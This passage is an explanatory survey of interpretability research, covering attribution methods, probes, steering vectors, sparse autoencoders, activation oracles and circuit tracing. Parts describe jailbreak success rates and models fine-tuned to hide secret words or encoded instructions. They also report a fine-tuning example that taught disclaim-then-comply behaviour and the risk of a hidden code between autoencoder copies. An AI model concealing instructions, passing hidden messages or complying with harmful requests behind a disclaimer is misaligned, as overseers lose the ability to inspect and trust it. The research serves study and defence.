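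In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small 2,550 times to average out this randomness. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on 1,024 passages and 50 more, each with one of those passages left out. The correlation between the estimated and actual effects of removing a passage averaged 0.40 for their method, LoRIF, and 0.36 for an older method, LoGRA.

The estimates for single passages were therefore rough, but the rankings were still useful. In a larger training set, removing the 1% of passages that LoRIF ranked highest raised perplexity (e to the power of the loss) by about 2.9 on average, whereas removing the 1% it ranked lowest reduced perplexity by 0.7. This comparison covered only ten test passages.

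### Finding the source of a fact

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions find the sentences that taught a model a fact. They trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. If one of the names was fairly uncommon, they also removed sentences that mentioned only that name. The full model knew 261 facts that the reduced model didn't, and they looked for the source of each.

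Of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores for each fact, at most 26% mentioned both halves of the fact, compared with 35% in a similar test on another collection of text. But with one method, 66% of the top ten on Wikipedia mentioned only one half, such as Paris without France. Some of these may be real causes, because a model that has often seen "Paris" may favour it as an answer. They still counted as misses, even though the researchers had removed some sentences of this kind to make the model lose the fact.

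Results for grammar were just as uneven. In the largest model, up to 86% of the top ten sentences for phrases like "There are few cars" contained the same construction, compared with at most 30% for phrases like "The boy hurt himself". BM25, a text-matching method, found the second construction every time. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, and all their models were far smaller than a modern chatbot.

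### When wording and influence disagree

Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, ranked 100,000 documents by text similarity (BM25) and by influence for each of 100 prompts. For a version of OLMo 2 with a billion weights, the two top-100 lists had 11% of their documents in common. Two unrelated rankings would share about 0.1%, so the methods agree far more than by chance, but their lists mostly differ.

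Li and colleagues compared LoRIF and LoGRA with RepSim, which finds documents with similar representations inside the network. They had Claude rate how relevant each method's top document was to the prompt and reply. They also trained the model for one more step on the documents each method found and measured how much the reply's probability rose.

| Method | Relevance of top document (1 to 5) | Effect of one more training step |
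|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 2.83 | 0.144 |
| LoGRA | 2.49 | 0.546 |
| LoRIF | 3.04 | 0.986 |

RepSim's documents looked more relevant than LoGRA's but had much less effect on the model. However, an extra training step shows only how the finished model reacts to seeing a document again, not what caused the original reply.

In one case, LoRIF and LoGRA both pointed to a fine-tuning example in which a user asks for a hateful monologue set in a fictional future. The assistant expresses concern, adds a disclaimer and then writes the monologue. This example had the most influence on many replies about other sensitive subjects, including verbal abuse and a negligence case, but RepSim didn't find it. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to add a disclaimer and then comply. Developers could test this by replacing the example with a refusal and retraining the model.

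### Cost and access

Ruis and colleagues estimate that ranking all the pretraining data for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining. Anders and colleagues needed about an hour on 16 graphics processors to rank 100,000 documents for one prompt. At that rate, ranking the 3.2 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches in seconds would take more than three and a half years.

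LoRIF reduces the computation needed by storing compressed gradients that researchers can reuse for later questions. Li and colleagues used it on a model with 70 billion weights, but only for 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Anders and colleagues suggest finding candidate documents by text matching and then ranking them by influence. This saves a lot of computation, but it would miss documents that influence a reply without sharing its wording, as the hateful monologue might.

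Outsiders usually can't use any of these methods on a commercial chatbot. Text matching requires the full training data, which many developers keep secret, and influence functions also require the model's weights. The links that some chatbots show beside an answer lead to pages the chatbot retrieved while answering, not to training documents. A developer could run OLMoTrace on its own data and show users the results, but Liu and colleagues note that this could expose copyrighted text, personal information and toxic material.

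## Finding and testing concepts inside the network

Training data can show where a chatbot may have picked up a habit, but not what its network represented while writing a particular reply, so researchers read the network's activations. A feature may be spread across thousands of activations, so most methods look for a direction rather than a single neuron. Researchers then change the activations along that direction and check whether the reply changes, because a network can contain information it never uses.

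### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads one feature from a model's activations. Researchers collect texts with and without the feature, run them through the model and record the activations. They then train the probe, leaving the model's own weights unchanged, to calculate

P(feature is present) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, and w · h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The constant b shifts the total, and σ is the function that turned reward gaps into probabilities in preference training.

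In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a probe to recognise harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat model. They tested it on other datasets and on jailbreaks (prompts that try to defeat a model's safety training) of kinds absent from its training data. Some test prompts were harmless tasks with alarming content, such as repeating a dangerous request in capital letters. The probe scored a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one about 99.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

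The activations therefore contain information about whether a request is harmful. It doesn't follow that Gemma uses this information when it decides whether to refuse. Suppose a model had only two activations, and four requests produced these values:

| Request | Activations | First activation minus second |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Harmful | (4, 2) | 2 |
| Harmless | (0, 0) | 0 |
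| Harmless | (2, 2) | 0 |

A probe with weights of 1 and −1 separates the two groups perfectly, even if the later layers use only the first activation. In that case, changing (2, 0) to (2, 2) switches the probe's output from harmful to harmless but leaves the model's reply unchanged. The probe would be just as accurate if the later layers ignored both activations.

A probe can also learn the wrong feature. In an early version of Smith and colleagues' training data, the harmless prompts included questions, but the harmful ones were all instructions. A probe could have scored well by recognising question marks. The researchers noticed this and cleaned the data before running the final tests.

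In an online discussion of the DeepMind results, a researcher claimed that directions found by probes work well for classification but are useless for changing a model's behaviour. Subtracting one group's average activations from the other's reportedly worked well for both purposes. This informal comment is weak evidence, but several larger studies have since relied on such subtractions.

### Directions from contrasts

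In the example above, the harmful requests have average activations of (3, 1) and the harmless ones (1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction

v = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)

The second activation varies from request to request but has the same average in both groups, so it cancels out. The same calculation works for a trait such as sycophancy if researchers compare replies that flatter the user with replies that don't.

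To test the direction, researchers add a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs, which they call steering:

new h = h + αv

If h is (1, 1), setting α to 1 moves it to (3, 1), the average for texts with the trait. Setting α to −0.5 moves it to (0, 1), which is further from the trait than the average for texts without it. If the model's replies change as expected, the direction can influence its behaviour.

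Steering can still mislead. The subtraction captures every average difference between the two groups, so if the flattering replies are also longer, v will partly represent length. Even a successful test shows only that shifting h along v changes replies, not that the model used v to produce the original reply. Researchers can test whether it did by removing the part of h along v and checking whether the reply changes.

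### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues automated this procedure in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Their software starts from a trait's name and a short description of it. A language model then writes pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it, along with questions likely to reveal it. The chatbot answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the persona vector is the difference between its average activations in the two cases. The main experiments covered the traits evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

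Adding a persona vector made the trait stronger in the models' replies. The vectors also tracked changes caused by fine-tuning. Chen, Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on many datasets. Some displayed a trait openly, while others only contained mistakes, for instance in maths or medical advice. For each fine-tuned model, they measured how far its average activations had moved along each vector and how strongly its replies showed the corresponding trait. The correlations between these two measures ranged from 0.76 to 0.97.

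Developers can take that measurement only after fine-tuning a model. To get an earlier warning, the researchers compared the replies in a dataset with the original model's replies to the same prompts. If the dataset's replies lay further along the "evil" vector, training on them tended to make the model more evil. Developers could use this comparison to find harmful examples before training, including some that look innocent to a reader.

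Subtracting a vector while the fine-tuned model was running reduced the unwanted trait, but strong steering also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Adding the trait's vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards did less damage. The vector already pushed the activations towards the trait, so training did not need to change the weights as much in that direction.

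*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes later work in which researchers made ten vectors, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality trait, and showed that the vectors can be combined. A developer might therefore be able to adjust several traits at once without retraining the model, though the side effects could also add up.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used contrasts to study the chatbot's character as a whole. They told three chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, such as a jester, a consultant or a ghost, and asked them 240 questions in each role. To find the Assistant Axis, they took each model's average activations when it answered as itself and subtracted the average across the roles it had fully adopted. This axis is similar to the direction along which the roles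 differ most, so roles seem to differ inside the network mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant.

Steering changed how the models described themselves and how they wrote. When the researchers told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, its reply named a laboratory at Alibaba as its developer. After they steered it away from the Assistant end of the axis, its reply gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style.

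The researchers also steered two base models towards the Assistant end, and the models then described themselves more often as therapists or consultants. This fits the persona selection model, which traces the Assistant back to pretraining.

Lu and colleagues then had other AI systems play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The chat models stayed near the Assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away from it when users described emotional problems or pressed the models about their own nature. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis.

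Models were more likely to answer a harmful question after a turn in which they had drifted away from the Assistant, though the correlation was only moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. The axis measures how far a model has moved from the Assistant but gives little information about which character has replaced it. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

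To limit the drift, the researchers used a method called activation capping. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position they allow, then

new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

With v = (1, 0) and τ = 2, an activation of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), while (3, 1) is unchanged. The software therefore intervenes only when the activation's component along v has drifted below τ, whereas ordinary steering shifts every activation by the same amount.

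Capping cut harmful replies to jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with almost no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the method might do somewhat worse on new ones. Many jailbreaks also still work. Without capping, those that gave the models a harmful role succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, and a 60% cut to even the lowest rate would leave 26%.

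### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and contrasts can only find features that researchers already have in mind. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers adopted because of superposition, build their own list. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which works out how strongly each feature on the list is present, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the original activations from those features:

z = ReLU(xW)

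x̂ = zD

Here x is the list of activations, z is the list of feature strengths and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training sets the encoder's weights, W, and the decoder's weights, D. Each row of D is one feature's direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write the training loss as

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using too many features, weighted by λ. A common choice for R(z) is the sum of the feature strengths.

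Suppose the activations are (3, 4), and the list contains feature A with direction (1, 0), feature B with direction (0, 1) and feature C with direction (0.6, 0.8). If λ is 0.1, the loss for three possible encodings is:

| Feature strengths | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 3, B = 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C = 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C = 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

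With the penalty, using one feature gives a lower loss than using two. Researchers hope that C will then correspond to a single concept, such as baseball, though the formula doesn't require this. The last row shows that the penalty also leads to small errors, because slightly understating C gives the lowest loss.

#### The Golden Gate Bridge test

The best-known demonstration is Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which applied sparse autoencoders to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's main chat models. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text.

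Anthropic researchers tested a feature representing the Golden Gate Bridge by fixing it at ten times its highest normal value. When they asked Claude about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This showed that the feature could strongly affect replies. But because the value was so far outside the normal range, the test gives little evidence of what the feature does in an ordinary conversation.

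The list of features was also incomplete. Claude could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. The autoencoders left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. If a chatbot's reason for a reply lies in that unexplained part, no list of active features will include it.

#### The comparison with probes

Smith and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders would help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma. They had expected a classifier that used a few meaningful features to work better on new jailbreaks than an ordinary probe, which might pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

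The best single autoencoder feature couldn't properly separate even the training examples. A classifier using about 20 features could, but it did worse than the ordinary probe on new kinds of prompt. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information. When the researchers trained a probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, its score on new kinds of prompt fell by 0.048, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the autoencoder that had extra chat training, the score still fell by 0.039. Better reconstruction might not solve the problem. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful an autoencoder is.

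Smith's team at DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after this result and similar ones elsewhere. Marks thinks they drew the wrong lesson from the probing experiment. He argues that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce a better classifier, because classifiers that rely on a few concepts don't necessarily perform better on new data. A member of the team replied that the failure still counts against sparse autoencoders if they are justified mainly by their usefulness.

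Marks's objection is good as a point about the theory of features. "Harmful" is a category that people defined for a dataset, and Gemma may have no single concept that matches it. The result is more damaging if the goal is to detect harmful requests, because developers can do that better by training a simple probe.

Sparse autoencoders may be more useful for finding patterns nobody thought to look for. Smith and colleagues discovered the question marks in their data because a question-mark feature was one of the best at separating the two groups. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found such accidental patterns with simpler methods too (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025).

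#### Curved representations

All the methods so far assume that a feature corresponds to a straight direction, with more of the feature further along it. This works badly for the days of the week, which repeat in a cycle. Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days in a loop, much as the small network described earlier placed numbers on a circle to add them. Ages, temperatures and colours also lie on curved lines or surfaces, which the researchers call manifolds.

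A sparse autoencoder can represent a curve using straight directions, but a reader may not recognise the result. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* distinguishes three possibilities:

- Shattering: each point on the curve has a feature of its own, such as one for each day.
- Compact capture: a small, fixed set of features works like a system of coordinates for the whole curve.
- Dilution: many features each cover part of the curve, and their parts overlap.

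Experiments on artificial data produced all three, but the autoencoders that Goodfire trained on real language models showed dilution. For temperature, one feature was labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another was about extreme heat. Both labels are reasonable, but neither shows that the network represents temperature as a continuous scale.

Curves may also explain why steering with one feature often works badly. If the seven days of the week were spaced evenly around a circle with a radius of 1, Monday and Thursday would be about 154 degrees apart. Activations halfway along the straight line between them would be only 0.22 from the centre, far from any of the days, and the model's replies there might make little sense. A path around the circle would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations along such curves, the probabilities of the model's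 answers changed smoothly. Goodfire reports that this gives better control than steering in a straight line.

On this account, many of the disappointing results with sparse autoencoders come from reading features one at a time. Two autoencoders trained on the same model may divide a curve differently, and both divisions can be valid. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for groups of features that tend to be active together, or to exclude each other, and try to reconstruct the curve from the group. They consider this the best option but not a reliable one, because some features belong to several curves. It is unclear how much curvature matters for traits such as sycophancy, where researchers have already used straight directions to predict and change what models do.

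### Turning activations into sentences

Even an accurate list of features needs interpretation, so some researchers now train language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. The two main versions are activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, and natural language autoencoders, which describe activations without needing a specific question.

#### Activation oracles

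In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) start with a copy of the model they want to study. They write a prompt that contains a question and some placeholder tokens, such as "? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" They then take activations from the original model, rescale them and add them to the copy's own activations at the placeholders. They train the copy on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions are about the instructions given to a chatbot, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and some are about the words just before or after the point where the researchers recorded the activations.

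The researchers tested the oracle's accuracy on models with known secrets. One set consisted of 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle usually got the secret word wrong, but it was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B received an encoded instruction that it had learned to follow but not reveal. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

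An oracle can also answer correctly without detecting anything the chatbot has worked out. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. If asked whether a chatbot considers its user angry, the oracle might recover the user's angry words and infer the anger from them, whether or not the chatbot had done so. The secret-word test is less open to this objection because the word doesn't appear in the text.

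Anthropic researchers who trained their own oracles found that simple changes in the wording of a question could raise or lower the scores by 10%. The oracles also gave confident but false answers. When the researchers asked one about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, it produced a made-up explanation about making brand names memorable. Such false answers can be hard to spot because the question gives an oracle material for a plausible guess.

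#### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's method of avoiding leading questions. The method uses two copies of the model, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation vector and writes a description of it, and the reconstructor tries to recover the vector from that description alone. Training rewards both for reducing the squared difference between the original vector and the reconstruction. The idea is the same as in a sparse autoencoder, except that a few hundred words of text replace the list of feature strengths.

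The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (error of the reconstruction / error from always guessing the average vector)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction has an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their descriptions also leave out part of what the activations contain.

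A high score doesn't guarantee that the descriptions mean what they appear to mean. The two copies could develop a private code, in which odd word choices carry information that a human reader would miss. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even as their scores rose. The researchers now first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, which keeps the descriptions readable. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

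The researchers also tested whether the descriptions identify causes of the model's output. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model began the second, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "carrots" with "cheese", had the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then most often ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", though the steering worked only about half the time and some results were odd.

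In that experiment, steering might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Claude for a random odd number but included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and Claude almost always gave an even one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference between the two versions. Claude gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit mentioned no particular number. This is better evidence that the description had captured something Claude was using. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

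Many details in the descriptions are false. For example, the verbalizer's description of a text about Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle that the text did not. Such errors remained about equally common throughout training. Claims about the general theme are right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Removing a true claim from a description also tends to harm the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this difference is too unreliable to show whether any single claim is true.

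These checks work because researchers can compare the claims with the text, but they have no similar record of what a model believes or intends. If a description says that Claude suspects a trick, the activations may represent that suspicion, or the verbalizer may have inferred it from other information in them. The verbalizer is itself a language model, as hard to read as the one it describes. A probe or a sparse autoencoder does a much simpler calculation, so it can add less that isn't in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions mainly to suggest hypotheses, including in safety audits, and test those hypotheses with other methods.

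The method is also hard to apply to long conversations. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation vector, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million tokens. The researchers consider much longer conversations impractical to describe in full, so they have to choose which parts to examine and may miss the point where the relevant concept was active.

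## Tracing the steps that lead to one reply

To find out which of a chatbot's active concepts led to its next word, researchers either replace parts of the calculation one at a time or map the whole calculation and then test the map.

### Copying activations between prompts

Researchers call the simplest method activation patching. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and completes the same sentence about Oakland with "Sacramento". A researcher wants to know which activations carry the information that makes the difference. As a measure, they take the score of "Austin" minus the score of "Sacramento". With invented numbers, the experiment might go like this:

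1. The researcher runs the original prompt, about Dallas, and saves the activations. The difference in scores is +3.
2. They run the altered prompt, about Oakland. The difference is −2.
3. They run the altered prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved value from the original prompt. The difference is now +2.

The share of the original answer that has returned is

(patched − altered) / (original − altered) = (2 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 4/5 = 80%

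In practice, researchers often copy a layer's entire output at one token, because a single number rarely has such a large effect.

A high percentage can be uninformative. Copying the whole vector from which the network calculates its final scores always restores 100%, whatever the earlier layers did. Several activations on the same path may each restore 80%, so the percentages aren't shares of the credit. The method also finds only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts are requests for a capital, so the activations that represent "capital" may be nearly identical in the two runs. Copying them would then change nothing, even though the model couldn't answer without them.

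Researchers can also copy an activation in the other direction, from the altered prompt into the original, to see whether it is necessary, though other layers may compensate for the change. Either way, they learn where the important information is but not what it means. Testing every neuron separately would also take about three million runs for a ten-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

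An attribution graph shows many steps at once and uses features that people can label. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Anthropic makes these graphs.

They first train a second network called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder takes a feed-forward layer's input and predicts the layer's output, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. The transcoder's features can therefore stand in for the layer's neurons. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* explored transcoders because a sparse autoencoder's features typically combine many neurons, each with its own non-linear function, making it hard to trace how one feature affects the next. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the predicted output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones.

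Replacing all the feed-forward layers with these features gives a "replacement model", which is a rough copy of the original. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, in a test that excluded tokens that were easy for the original to predict. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model.

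To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the copy. If a number in a layer's output is 5 in the original model but the copy's features add up to only 4.2, they add an error term of 0.8. They also hold the attention layers' shares at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then produces exactly the same output as Claude, but this is no evidence that the two work in the same way, because the researchers added whatever was missing.

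With the attention fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

strength of connection = activation of the first feature × weight between the two

A feature that promotes the word "Austin" might receive 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 from a "Texas" feature, 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 from a "say a capital" feature and 0.5 from error terms. The feature is active if the total, 2.5, exceeds its threshold. "Texas" supplies 48% of the input and "say a capital" supplies 32%. The remaining 20%, from the error terms, is unexplained.

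Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software removes those with little influence on the answer. To measure influence, it multiplies the shares along each path and adds up the results. If "Texas" supplies 48% of the input to the "Austin" feature, and that feature supplies 60% of the input to the final score, the path carries 0.48 × 0.6, or about 29%. A direct connection from "Texas" that supplied another 10% would bring its influence to 39%. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the items in the graph and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of features may remain, so the researchers group similar ones by hand, such as several that all respond to Texas.

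The finished graph describes the replacement model, so each step in it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test these hypotheses, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original model, often by reversing the sign of their activations. They then check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. The graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of removing the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change, but the errors grew over later layers. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and reported results for the range of layers where the effect was largest. A successful test is therefore better evidence for a graph's outline than for its details.

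### A capital, a rhyme and an unfamiliar name

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

For the Dallas prompt, the researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. Together, the Texas and capital-name features raised the score of "Austin". A direct connection from Dallas to Austin was also active, so Claude seems to have used a memorised association as well as the two-step route through Texas.

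When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. In a stronger test, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from the Oakland prompt. Claude then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. That answer is hard to explain unless Claude was using the state as an intermediate step. The same swap sometimes worked for places that aren't US states, but it required a stronger intervention.

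The researchers also studied the couplet about a rabbit that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break before the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also affected the word "like" earlier in the line, by activating features that usually come before a comparison. The researchers had expected Claude to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

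Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Claude write a line that ended in "habit". Steering had this effect only at the line break. When the researchers switched on features for "rabbit" or "green" there in a sample of 25 poems, Claude ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases, often rewriting the whole line to lead up to it. This is good evidence that the features influence the line and not just its last word. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some, or Claude may not always plan.

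Another set of graphs helps explain why Claude sometimes admits it doesn't know an answer and sometimes makes one up. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Claude continued with "Pickleball", the kind of guess that pretraining rewards. When a user asked about Batkin in a chat, Claude replied that it couldn't find a sports figure of that name.

According to Lindsey and colleagues, the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so Claude declines by default, and unfamiliar names strengthen these features. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for well-known people and answerable questions suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude replies "Basketball". When the researchers switched on these "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, Claude named a sport apparently at random, in one case chess.

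The mechanism can also misfire without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them enough, Claude declined to answer. A familiar name can switch off the default even when Claude has no reliable answer, so Claude produces a plausible guess.

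This account is incomplete. Switching on the "unknown name" features didn't make Claude decline the question about Jordan, although the graph suggested it might. The successful interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations. The misfire is probably one of several causes of invented facts.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those examples, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model was doing.

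The largest gap is attention. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that an attention layer selected that word because the word before it was "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the text around option B, but didn't show how Claude had recognised 1945 as correct. That step was the most interesting part of the calculation, and it took place in the attention shares that the researchers had fixed.

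Error terms can hide just as much. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for malware in a request with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and Claude refused. Nearly everything at the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. This is a serious weakness for investigating jailbreaks, which often use unusual text of this kind.

A graph also normally shows only active features. In the Michael Jordan example, the important event was that the "can't answer" features were switched off. The researchers found this by comparing questions about known and unknown people, but someone starting with a single prompt might not know which of the millions of inactive features to look for.

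The transcoder may also divide concepts differently than a reader would. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some contexts. A graph may also be simpler than the model, since one cross-layer feature can replace a long chain of similar features. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced them all to features in the first layer. If Claude really uses such a chain, the shorter graph is easier to read but misrepresents the calculation.

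Lindsey and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, plus time for the follow-up tests. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a similar figure of a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph explains one token, so understanding a graph for every token in a 200-token reply would take 200 to 400 hours, although many tokens wouldn't need one.

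### Replications and neuron circuits

Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku because they don't have its weights, but they can apply the method to other models. Anthropic has released software for this, and Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes one attempt. In a larger project, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues worked with researchers from Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind to replicate and extend the work. The larger project isn't an independent check, since the original researchers took part.

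Some later tools also show what causes attention to move. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring how models work internally, offers graphs of Qwen3-1.7B that include features for the attention layers. A user can see which pairs of features caused attention to move from one token to another, information that was missing in the "Aunt Sally" example. However, the model has only 1.7 billion weights.

Arora and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, avoid the replacement model by tracing circuits through the original neurons. Their software uses gradients to estimate how much each neuron affects an answer. For subject-verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are", a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough. inneratom-ai found that many models need tens of thousands of neurons for each token, but those models have to predict all kinds of text, whereas a circuit has to account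 for only one choice.

Using neurons avoids the need to train a transcoder and removes the risk that a substitute works differently from the model. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting graphs are as good as those built with transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features did substantially better than neurons on all their measures. This may be because they selected neurons by strength of activation, whereas Transluce's software selects them by their effect on the answer. Subject-verb agreement is a much simpler behaviour than planning a rhyme, so success with it doesn't show that neuron circuits would remain small for harder tasks.

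### Networks trained to have small circuits

Another approach is to train a new network whose circuits are simple from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by setting most weights to zero after each training step, keeping only the largest in each matrix. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had only a few connections for a researcher to follow.

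The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it while everything outside the circuit was held at its average activation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the circuit's task.

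One circuit controls whether the model ends quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. An early feed-forward layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

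Another circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. A simple list needs one, and a nested list, which is a list inside another list, needs two. The model calculates the average number of opening brackets per token and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. A simple list of ten tokens has an average of 0.1, and a nested list of the same length has 0.2. But a nested list of 40 tokens has an average of only 0.05, so the circuit should mistake it for a simple one.

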